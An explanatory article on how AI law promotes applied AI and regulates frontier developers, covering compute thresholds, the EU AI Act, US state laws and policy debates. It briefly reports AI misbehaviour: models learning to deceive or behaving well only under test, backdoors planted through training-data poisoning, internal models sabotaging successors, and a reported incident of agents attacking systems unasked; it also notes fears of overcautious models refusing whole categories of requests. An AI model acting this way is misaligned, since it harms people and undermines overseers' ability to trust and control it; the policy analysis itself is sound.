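# Promoting Applied AI and Regulating Frontier AI: How AI Law Treats the Two

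## What applied AI, frontier AI and superintelligence mean in law

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) pursue two aims that call for different rules. Governments want businesses, hospitals and public offices to use AI widely, hoping to raise productivity and improve services. Many also fear that the most capable systems could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. A government can promote the use of AI, impose duties on the few companies that build the most capable systems, ban the building of systems above a certain level of capability, or combine these measures. The debate intensified in 2026. *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026) describes a dispute in the United States over whether to slow development, and a debate among lawmakers there over a mandatory "kill switch".

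Applied AI means AI put to a particular use, such as reading scans or screening job applicants, whatever model it runs on. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many uses. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Superintelligence means AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though the bills that would ban it define it in different ways.

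Applied AI and frontier AI overlap. A law firm that drafts a lease with a leading chatbot is using applied AI that runs on a frontier model. Legislatures also define frontier AI differently and use different names for it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists "dual-use foundation models" in a 2023 US executive order, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act, and "frontier models" among researchers, companies and some legislators, and warns that these terms are not synonymous.

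### Where law can act between training and use

To train a frontier model, a developer collects text, images and computer code, then uses thousands of chips to adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it predicts that data well. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The developer tests it and then releases it, either as an online service or as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Other firms adapt the model, for example by training it a little further on their own data (fine-tuning) or connecting it to databases and search engines, and then build it into a product. Somebody then uses that product on a patient, a borrower or a pupil.

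Lawmakers can regulate AI at any of these points. Some duties begin during development. In the European Union (EU), a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a set computing-power threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. California's frontier law covers companies that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Other duties apply to the finished model, products built from it, or how people use those products. Lawmakers can also regulate the company as a whole, including activities not tied to a single model, such as how it vets its staff.

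Most proposals for regulating AI fall into one of three groups. A use-based rule depends on what an AI system is used for. It can punish harm afterwards, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that many use-based regimes impose duties in advance. A model-based rule depends on properties of the model, such as its capabilities or the amount of computation used to train it. An entity-based rule depends on properties of the company, such as its revenue or research spending.

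The choice matters because different people along the chain have different knowledge and control. A firm that builds a model for one task usually knows the customer and the purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model often does not, and Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that this makes it hard to hold the developer responsible for harm it could not foresee. Users know their own purpose but may know little about the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a model can acquire dangerous traits during training, such as a tendency to deceive, and that users will generally have little ability to detect them.

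### Training compute

Many model-based rules depend on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. This is one elementary step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. A compute threshold is the total number of these operations above which a rule applies. FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, which measures the speed of chips.

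A chip that performs a thousand trillion (10^15) operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Ten thousand such chips running together without pause would take about four months.

The EU uses two lower compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video will normally count as general-purpose. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and extra duties apply. The developer may argue that its model is less capable, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties.

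Compute appealed to lawmakers for practical reasons. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a 2023 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that for a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability and is relatively easy to define, measure and verify. Training runs above a high threshold also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so such a threshold automatically exempts small developers. How well compute still indicates a model's danger is disputed.

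### What enabling laws and frontier rules contain

An enabling law is one whose main purpose is to promote AI development and use. Its simplest tool is to provide funding or computing power. It can also give firms access to data they need to train or check a system, which privacy law may otherwise block. A regulatory sandbox lets firms test products under supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. Liability relief protects a firm from certain lawsuits, usually if it meets set conditions. In the United States, companies also seek preemption, where federal law displaces state law, so that they face one set of rules instead of many.

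Rules for frontier AI range from disclosure requirements to bans. The lightest require a developer to publish a safety framework, which is its written plan for finding and reducing severe risks from its models. Stricter laws also require the developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents to a regulator, and protect the models from theft. A licensing system would go further and forbid companies to release, or even train, a frontier model without permission. A ban would prohibit some systems altogether.

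A single statute can both promote and restrict AI. California's frontier law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, according to the official digest on CalMatters. It also creates CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation gives smaller firms a simplified form for their technical documentation and lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. It also bans AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent. This ban depends on how a system is used and applies from 2 December 2026. An EU-level sandbox will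 open in 2028, according to the European Commission.

### A hospital triage tool under the three kinds of rule

Suppose a public hospital in the EU buys a tool that ranks patients by urgency as they arrive at its emergency department. A small firm built the tool on a large developer's frontier model, which it accesses over the internet. Each kind of rule assigns duties very differently.

| | Use-based rule | Model-based rule | Entity-based rule |
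|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Oversight by trained staff, monitoring, logs, notice to patients | None | None |
| Small firm | Quality system, technical file, conformity assessment, registration | None, unless it retrains the model heavily | None |
| Model developer | Information and technical access for the small firm | Documentation; for the most capable models also testing, incident reports and security | Duties covering the whole company |

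The AI Act's high-risk regime is the fullest example of a use-based rule. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance classifies a nearly identical system as high-risk, one that prioritises emergency patients without performing clinical assessment or diagnosis. A tool that also diagnosed patients would generally come under medical device rules. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* text of the Act ties to what the supplier states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Act calls the small firm the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer".

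The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires the hospital to follow the tool's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The hospital must keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell both staff and patients that the tool is in use. If the hospital has reason to think the tool endangers patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and alert the supplier and the authorities. As a public body, it must also check that the tool is listed in an EU database, and must not use it if it isn't.

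Most of the preparatory work falls on the small firm. The duties listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* include a quality management system, technical documentation, registration and a conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating before sale that a system meets the Act's requirements. The firm must also correct faults found later. To do all this, it needs to know something about the underlying model, so the European Union's 2026 amendments require the developer and the firm to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the firm will get. The hospital could take on the firm's legal role as provider if it used a system sold for another purpose to rank patients, a shift that Wang and colleagues describe.

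Other use-based laws would divide legal duties differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required developers, distributors and users alike to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to services such as healthcare.

Model-based duties would bind the developer even if no hospital bought the tool. Under *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, the developer must document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, along with risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the small firm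 would take on a model developer's duties only if its own fine-tuning used more than a third of the original training compute, which a firm of that size could hardly afford. The developer's duties have applied since August 2025, while those of the firm and the hospital for this kind of triage tool begin in December 2027.

An entity-based rule would start with the developer's spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The hospital and the small firm spend far less than that. The rule would cover the developer even if the triage tool ran on one of its small, cheap models, and could also require it to guard algorithmic secrets, watch for sabotage by employees and manage models that it uses only in-house. Ball and Ramakrishnan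 propose this only for frontier risks and leave open how to regulate narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims.

New York's RAISE Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and keeps its heaviest duties for those with revenue of about $500 million or more. Companies that only use others' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so a New York hospital and its supplier would normally have no duties under the Act. The position is less clear for a supplier that fine-tunes a frontier model. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the FLOP count includes both the original training and any later training of the same model, so such a supplier would have reason to take legal advice.

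None of the three covers every way the tool could fail. The developer's duty to protect its model from theft does not help a patient whom the tool ranks too low if the nurse trusts the ranking, and the hospital's logs would not prevent the theft. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, distinguishes two layers of law, with frontier statutes that address mass casualties or billion-dollar damage and apply to how companies build models, and laws on discrimination and data misuse that apply to how people use them.

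### How the divide arose

Early AI rules classified systems by use because most systems had only one use. For years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, regulators applied existing rules on employment, credit and housing to software that scored applicants or predicted defaults. The European Commission also classified systems by use when it proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, a date given in the *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The first draft did not cover general-purpose models; legislators added rules for them as generative AI spread, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Such models are hard to classify by use. A hiring tool and a credit scorer raise similar questions of fairness, and an evaluator can test each against its one task. A model that writes children's stories, legal briefs and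 computer code has no single task to test it against, and Wang and colleagues find no shared regulatory objective that connects its uses.

Proposals aimed at the models themselves followed in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published that July by a group from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It gave three reasons why rules for particular sectors would leave gaps: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly through copying, open release or theft. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to regulators, and enforcement, possibly including licences. The paper described its own definition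 as too imprecise for a statute, and mentioned 10^26 FLOP as a level that perhaps no model had yet reached. The US executive order of that autumn adopted the same figure. By August 2026, as Maldonado reports, California, New York, Illinois and the EU all had statutes on the most capable general-purpose models, and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives would add a federal definition.

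## The case for promoting applied AI and regulating only its uses

Frontier statutes depart from the way governments have usually treated new technology. No single law dictates how companies build computers, but someone who uses a computer to commit fraud is liable for the fraud. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that lawmakers should treat AI the same way. When someone attacks a person with a hammer, Perault writes, the law punishes the attacker, but "lawmakers don't create a separate legal regime to dictate how hammers are made". On this view, governments should help businesses and public services use AI and punish harmful uses, but not regulate how companies train models.

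Three camps hold versions of this position. One opposes most new rules on models. It includes a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and employs Perault as its head of AI policy, and free-market research groups such as the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute. R Street warns that China wins if "fear-based policies" hold back American AI. The camp makes exceptions. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* lists nine aims for Congress, including a national transparency standard for models and protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, a Cato commentary, accepts that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry if it replaces differing state laws. Some members of the Congress elected in November 2026 want heavier rules, and Londono (2026),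 in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a presidential veto as a chance to win lighter ones.

Others want to update existing sector laws. In *Shaping the AI Revolution*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mittelsteadt (2024) proposes that federal agencies state how their current statutes apply to AI. The government would then publish a map of who regulates whom, and Congress would fill the gaps.

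The remaining camp consists of the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan. They expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI, and urge governments to reform institutions and make society better at withstanding harm.

### Economic gains come from adoption

Thomas Edison's first electric bulbs, in 1879, lasted a few hours or days, while gas lamps lasted months. By 1930 most American factories, offices and homes had electricity. Mittelsteadt concludes that even a promising invention "matters little if no one uses it". *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, develops the point by separating new AI methods, such as language models, from the products that firms build with them and from the adoption of those products. People have to learn to use a product, and organisations then have to change how they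 work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades. In a presentation of the same name for the World Bank, Narayanan noted that perhaps 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Proponents argue that governments should put their effort into adoption, because economic gains arrive when organisations use AI well, and learning to do so takes longer than inventing new models. In a presentation, Narayanan recommends investing in worker training, AI literacy, open data and energy infrastructure. Mittelsteadt adds that a society discovers a technology's faults by using it widely, because laboratory tests can't reveal them all.

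This is a good argument for promoting adoption, but it does not show that governments should avoid rules on models. Use-based rules fall on the organisations that adopt AI. In the triage example, the hospital had several duties under the EU's use-based rule and none under a model-based rule. Dean Ball warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that relying heavily on users to assess risks in advance would burden firms throughout the economy.

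Supporters reply that they want a lighter approach, in which courts and agencies enforce general laws against harmful conduct after it occurs and require no new paperwork beforehand. This position is consistent, but it is a stronger objection to the EU's high-risk rules than to frontier statutes. It is no reason to think that duties on a handful of developers would slow the adoption of AI by hospitals and shops.

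### Harm occurs in use, where law already applies

Perault's hammer comparison also assumes that AI harms people when someone uses it, and that in most cases the law already forbids the harm. Fraud, discrimination and deceptive trading are illegal whether or not the wrongdoer used AI, and a rule about the mathematics behind a model would not change a fraudster's liability. Perault concludes that governments protect the public best by enforcing these laws, which may require technical training for prosecutors and better coordination between agencies.

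Sector regulators already apply existing rules to AI, which supports the argument. Mittelsteadt reports that by autumn 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 900 medical devices that use AI, under a process that covers all devices. The Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices. Agencies can also adjust procedures that fit AI badly. The FDA, for example, proposed a more flexible approval process for software that keeps changing after it goes on sale.

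Ball makes the best-known objection to regulating only uses. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, a purely use-based regime would require the police to respond to each fraud, while the company whose model made them possible might face no consequences. That company would have little legal reason to prevent the next 10,000, and taxpayers would pay for the policing, which Ball considers unjust. In the same paper, Ball still opposes a central AI regulator and expects prosecution after the fact to remain the main way of policing crimes committed with AI.

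a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* replies that a rule on development is "a bank shot", while a rule against harm "aims straight at the target". Prosecuting fraudsters, it argues, prevents more fraud than asking every toolmaker to assess how someone might misuse a tool. The guide would have courts presume that the user is liable for what a model produces at the user's request. A victim could overturn that presumption where the developer was clearly at fault, for instance by designing a product to commit wrongdoing. Enforcement agencies would get more money, staff and technical expertise.

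The guide accepts that developers are better placed than users to make a model safer. Its concern is that the threat of lawsuits would make developers too cautious, so that their products would refuse whole categories of request and become much less useful.

How well this answers Ball depends on what the developer in the example could easily have done. The developer may see thousands of similar requests even if each police force sees only one victim. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only developers can take primary responsibility. A developer that neglected this monitoring without intending any crime would probably escape liability under a16z's presumption.

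However, the guide also allows a narrow duty of care where a developer could reasonably have anticipated the harm and meaningfully contributed to it. After the first 10,000 frauds, a developer could easily anticipate more. A supporter who accepts that duty has conceded Ball's main point, and the remaining dispute is over how much care the law should require. Neither approach deals well with criminals who run an open-weight model on their own machines, because the model's developer often cannot monitor them.

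Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, dispute the premise that existing law is adequate. They see "regulatory debt" in governments' reliance on laws written for other industries and purposes. They compare it to technical debt, which programmers build up when they patch old code instead of rebuilding it, making each later change harder. They want Congress to create a new expert agency.

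Mittelsteadt's programme of reviewing and repairing statutes partly answers this objection, but when a 2020 executive order told US agencies to identify their powers over AI, only 12% complied. Mittelsteadt blames the order's timing, weeks before a change of president, and proposes making a named office responsible for the work.

### Rules on models burden research and favour incumbents

A rule that delays or restricts a general-purpose model affects every product that runs on it. Compliance also has fixed costs, and while a large company can assign dozens of lawyers to a new law, many start-ups have none. Perault concludes from this that rules on models hold back useful innovation and protect the largest firms from competition. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* describes the politics of AI regulation as an alliance of "baptists and bootleggers", in which idealists campaign to protect the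 public and opportunists join them to protect their market share. In a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, three of the firm's staff say that legal uncertainty already discourages companies from releasing open-source models.

The firm has a financial interest in this argument because it invests in the start-ups it wants to protect. It replies that its funds run for 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money if unsafe products destroyed public trust.

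A stronger objection is that frontier statutes already spare small companies. New York, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with high revenue. Ball also doubts that incumbents seek regulation to keep out competitors, observing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such rules in recent decades. Ball worries more that other interest groups, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers, could press a central AI regulator to restrict products that compete with them, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's output.

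Supporters reply that exemptions based on compute do not last, because as chips improve, a threshold that once caught only the largest companies begins to catch small ones. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, the investor Guido Appenzeller says that any number in a law is "just a time bomb" and suggests that revenue may identify start-ups better.

If lawmakers adopt a revenue test, the argument about small firms is much weaker against frontier rules. It is still strong against broad paperwork for users and against differing state laws. The worry about research also remains, because start-ups build on the large developers' models and any delay to those models would affect them.

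### Early rules freeze mistaken predictions

In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong cryptography out of foreign hands by limiting exported software to 40-bit encryption keys, which were weak enough to break. Officials did not foresee that companies would resist maintaining separate domestic and international versions. According to Freethink's *Governing AGI*, by Rohit Krishnan, the weaker standard became the global default and undermined security even in the United States.

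Supporters of waiting fear the same outcome with AI. Nobody can reliably predict which risks will matter or how developers will build future systems, and statutes are hard to change once in force. A legislature that acts early may therefore lock in a wrong guess. Ball gives a recent example in which many compute thresholds failed to cover the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from training after the main run.

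The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, argues in its comments that waiting has an "option value", because it lets a government learn more before committing itself.

An example shows when this works. Suppose a rule would cost the economy an unrecoverable $1 billion, there is a 10% chance that the risk it addresses is real, and a year's wait would settle the question. Suppose also that the rule would prevent the harm completely. Acting now costs $1 billion for certain. Waiting costs nothing if the risk is not real, but if it is, the country pays for the rule and suffers a year of harm.

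If that year's harm would be $5 billion, waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × (1 + 5), or $0.6 billion, and is the better choice. If the harm would be $20 billion, the expected cost of waiting is $2.1 billion and acting now is better. More generally, if the risk has probability *p* of being real, the rule costs *C*, and a real risk would cause harm *D* during the delay, waiting is better when *p* × *D* is less than (1 − *p*) × *C*.

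The option-value argument thus favours waiting when society can repair the harm at modest cost, and acting when the harm could be catastrophic, even if catastrophe is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows *p*. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Austin ML Journal Club's summary of their essay, says they think estimates of AI risk lack anything like the accident records that insurers use to set prices. But without *p*, nobody can show that waiting is better either.

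Legislators can also limit the harm from a mistaken rule. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends that AI rules expire on a set date and undergo regular review. This advice is sensible, but it weakens the case for waiting, because a rule based on a bad prediction would not stay in force for long. A duty to publish a safety framework also depends less on prediction than a technical standard such as a 40-bit limit, since the company can revise its framework as models change.

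### Normal technology, institutional reform and resilience

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called AI "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. They used the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend treating it as a tool that humans can and should control. They considered superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, and argued that drastic measures against it would do harm if AI turned out to be normal. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restated the core claim: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed."

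Critics have attacked the predictions in particular. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that both predictions may turn out to be wrong.

The newer statement of this view gives more weight to AI's power. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced the research organisation STABL. They expect advanced AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect its effects on society to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change.

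Kapoor and colleagues criticise technology executives who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and people who want to preserve existing professions and procedures whatever the consequences. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They also regret bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, so they would loosen some rules on use.

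Supporters of regulating only AI's uses mainly want to address its dangers through resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Kapoor and Narayanan explain this approach in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). When computer worms first spread across the internet, defenders responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For biological threats, Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker used AI.

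They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They think an intervention needs stronger justification the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the essay in reply to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepts their account of slow economic change but argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, and that this could justify blocking the release of some products. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker can use a new capability without reorganising a company first. But they argue that limits on release would help for only a few months, until open-weight models caught up, and that governments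 should focus on preparing for that moment.

A few months could still matter to a hospital repairing its systems, and they accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They also support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Their position therefore leaves room for some rules on models, unlike Perault's 2025 argument. Its practical weakness is that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they admit that the US government is not known for doing these things well.

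Other scholars accept that AI is a normal technology but draw different conclusions. Paul Ohm, reviewing the work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that it opposes only aggressive safety laws, not laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Ohm thinks its emphasis on resilience neglects the power of a few large companies. Ramzanali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, points out that governments have normally regulated such companies. When railways carried 90% of America's coal, legislators controlled their prices. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the cloud computing market, and Ramzanali would require them to serve all customers on equal terms.

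The view also depends on how AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their 2025 guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that improves them. In *The missing quadrant*, Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents wrote in the first tests. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models.

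## The case for binding rules on frontier developers

Rules on use take effect when somebody uses an AI system. Supporters of binding rules on frontier developers argue that some of the worst dangers arise earlier, inside the company that trains the model, where customers can do little about them. They add that few companies train frontier models, so the law can bind those companies and leave nearly everyone else alone.

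### Why rules on use can come too late

Theft is the simplest example. A model's weights are computer files, and a thief who copies them has the whole model and can train away its refusals. Criminals and hostile governments will ignore rules on how to use the model, so the law can do more by requiring the developer to guard the files.

Developers also use models internally before they sell them. A company might use a new model to help build its successor or to watch its own networks for intruders. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if that model worked against the company's intentions, it could damage later models or weaken the company's defences, even without any customers using it.

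A developer could also lose control of a system during testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) cites an incident that year in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier developer that competes with OpenAI.

After release, one model's flaw can reach every product built on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an attacker who plants text in a model's training data so that a certain signal later makes the model malfunction. The hospital in the triage example can check whether its nurses correct bad rankings, but neither it nor the small firm that built the tool can search the underlying model's training data. If the developer finds and repairs the flaw, it protects all the products at once.

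Developers already have reasons to be careful, since an accident would drive away customers and invite lawsuits. Competition weakens those reasons. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $200 million in sales lost to a rival, and would cut the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. The testing would be worth 0.01 × $50 billion, or $500 million, to society. But if the developer would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion in damages, the testing would save it only $50 million in expected liability, so it would lose money by being careful. A rule that made the rival test for another month too would remove most of the $200 million loss.

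According to Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that company heads who warn about AI are signalling that government must broker an agreement among them or impose control. One company head told Russell that governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

The last step in the argument is that frontier developers can easily afford safety rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. A few dozen safety staff at each would add little to that. By contrast, they calculate that Texas's HB 1709, a bill regulating uses of AI, could have required a business to write an impact assessment just for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

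Someone who accepts this argument can therefore favour lighter rules on applied AI, as Amodei does in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). For products that AI helps to develop, such as medicines, Amodei worries more about regulators slowing progress than missing risks, and wants drug agencies to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and trials.

The steps in this argument don't all support equally strict rules. The case for requiring developers to secure model weights relies on few predictions because the weights are already valuable to thieves, although a theft adds less harm if open-weight models match the stolen model within months. The case for stopping a release depends on how dangerous the model is and whether anyone can measure the danger.

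### From disclosure to licensing

Transparency duties, such as publishing a safety framework, are the least demanding rules for developers. Amodei defends them as the right approach for 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed statute might have missed the important ones. Disclosure would supply evidence for more precise rules later. But a company can honestly disclose poor precautions without having to improve them. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify going beyond transparency.

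An independent audit lets outsiders check a developer's claims. The framework summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Amodei's September essay goes further and proposes that evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, as supervisors do at some banks. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. An auditor who exposes a danger may still be unable to stop a release, and one whose income depends on the developer may hesitate to criticise it.

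In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sets out a gradual route to licensing. Companies would first notify the government of a large training run, then submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear plants. Later they might need approval before training and again before release. Auditors could check data centres for secret runs, and only companies in the scheme would be allowed to amass the necessary chips. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of compute, and says the plan would be much less attractive if methods that need less compute took over.

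Anthropic's framework would let the government "block or deter" a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with fines tied to global revenue. This stops short of a full licence, because the developer could release a model unless the regulator blocked it, rather than having to wait for approval. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, which may be often.

Entity-based regulation determines which companies and activities the law covers, and it can include any of these duties, from disclosure to a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier developers are more like banks than drug makers. A regulator can approve a drug once, because a pill already on the shelf does not usually become riskier when its maker changes a procedure. A bank's failure can turn a safe financial product into a dangerous one at any moment, so regulators watch the whole bank. A model's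 safety similarly depends on the software around it, the company's defences and what else the company is running. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, and a harmless agent might become dangerous when paired with a weaker model that holds data on pathogens.

They also think spending is a steadier trigger than a model's properties, because the leading companies change more slowly than the models do. A trigger based on dangerous behaviour would be worse still, because a developer could escape regulation by not looking for it. Lawmakers could use spending on research, chips, or both. But a company with a cheap new method could build a frontier model while spending too little to be covered. Anthropic's framework combines the approaches by covering models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends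 over $1 billion on AI research and development.

The table follows one model through its life cycle. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not commit to a particular list of duties, so the entity-based column shows duties that suit entity-based coverage.

| Stage | Transparency | Independent audit | Licensing | Entity-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Publish a safety framework | Show evaluators the training plans | Submit a safety case and, in strict versions, wait for approval | Vet staff and guard secret methods |
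| Training and internal use | Report serious incidents | Let evaluators observe the work | Prove security and admit data-centre auditors | Control how all the company's models are used in-house |
| Before release | Publish test results | Have an outsider review the tests | Wait for permission | Check how the model works with the company's other systems |
| After release | Update risk reports | Repeat the review | Fix or withdraw the model if ordered | Keep monitoring the whole company |

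Suppose a week before launch, tests suggest that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under a pure transparency law, the company must publish the result but may still launch, unless the law also binds it to a framework that forbids the launch. An outside auditor may publicly contradict the company's claim that its filters are good enough. A licensing authority can refuse permission until the company fixes the problem. These measures may not cover the copy that the company's own staff are already using. Entity-based coverage is meant to close that gap.

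### Three meanings of legal and ethical compliance

Most of these duties concern how a developer tests, documents and protects a model. A company complies by doing this work properly, even if the model then produces defamatory statements.

Other laws set requirements for what a system produces, however diligent its developer was. For example, the EU bans AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent. Output rules suit harms that people can recognise when they see them. But a regulator relying on these rules alone would not learn that thieves had copied a model's weights, or that a model behaves well only while it is being tested.

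A third meaning is that the model itself obeys the law, even when its user or owner orders otherwise. An agent that runs a company's accounts would refuse to falsify them, as an honest accountant would. Amodei's June essay explains that this could matter in government because soldiers may refuse an unlawful order, while a fully automated drone army might carry it out. He therefore wants such weapons to be subject to courts and legislation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes an additional, external check, under which US agencies could use AI for certain protected purposes only after Congress had approved the particular system, including its guardrails and its permitted and forbidden uses.

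Building a law-abiding model is hard because laws conflict across borders and the legality of an act often depends on facts the model can't check. A model that obeys the law may also behave unethically, since the law permits many cruel or dishonest acts and some governments pass unjust laws. A legislature that demands "ethical and legal AI" therefore needs to say which of the two it wants, because a developer could achieve one without the other.

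### Amodei and Russell on slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei argued that frontier companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and the attacks by OpenAI's agents suggested what a more capable group might do. He proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Companies would continue training models under this plan. Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but by 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

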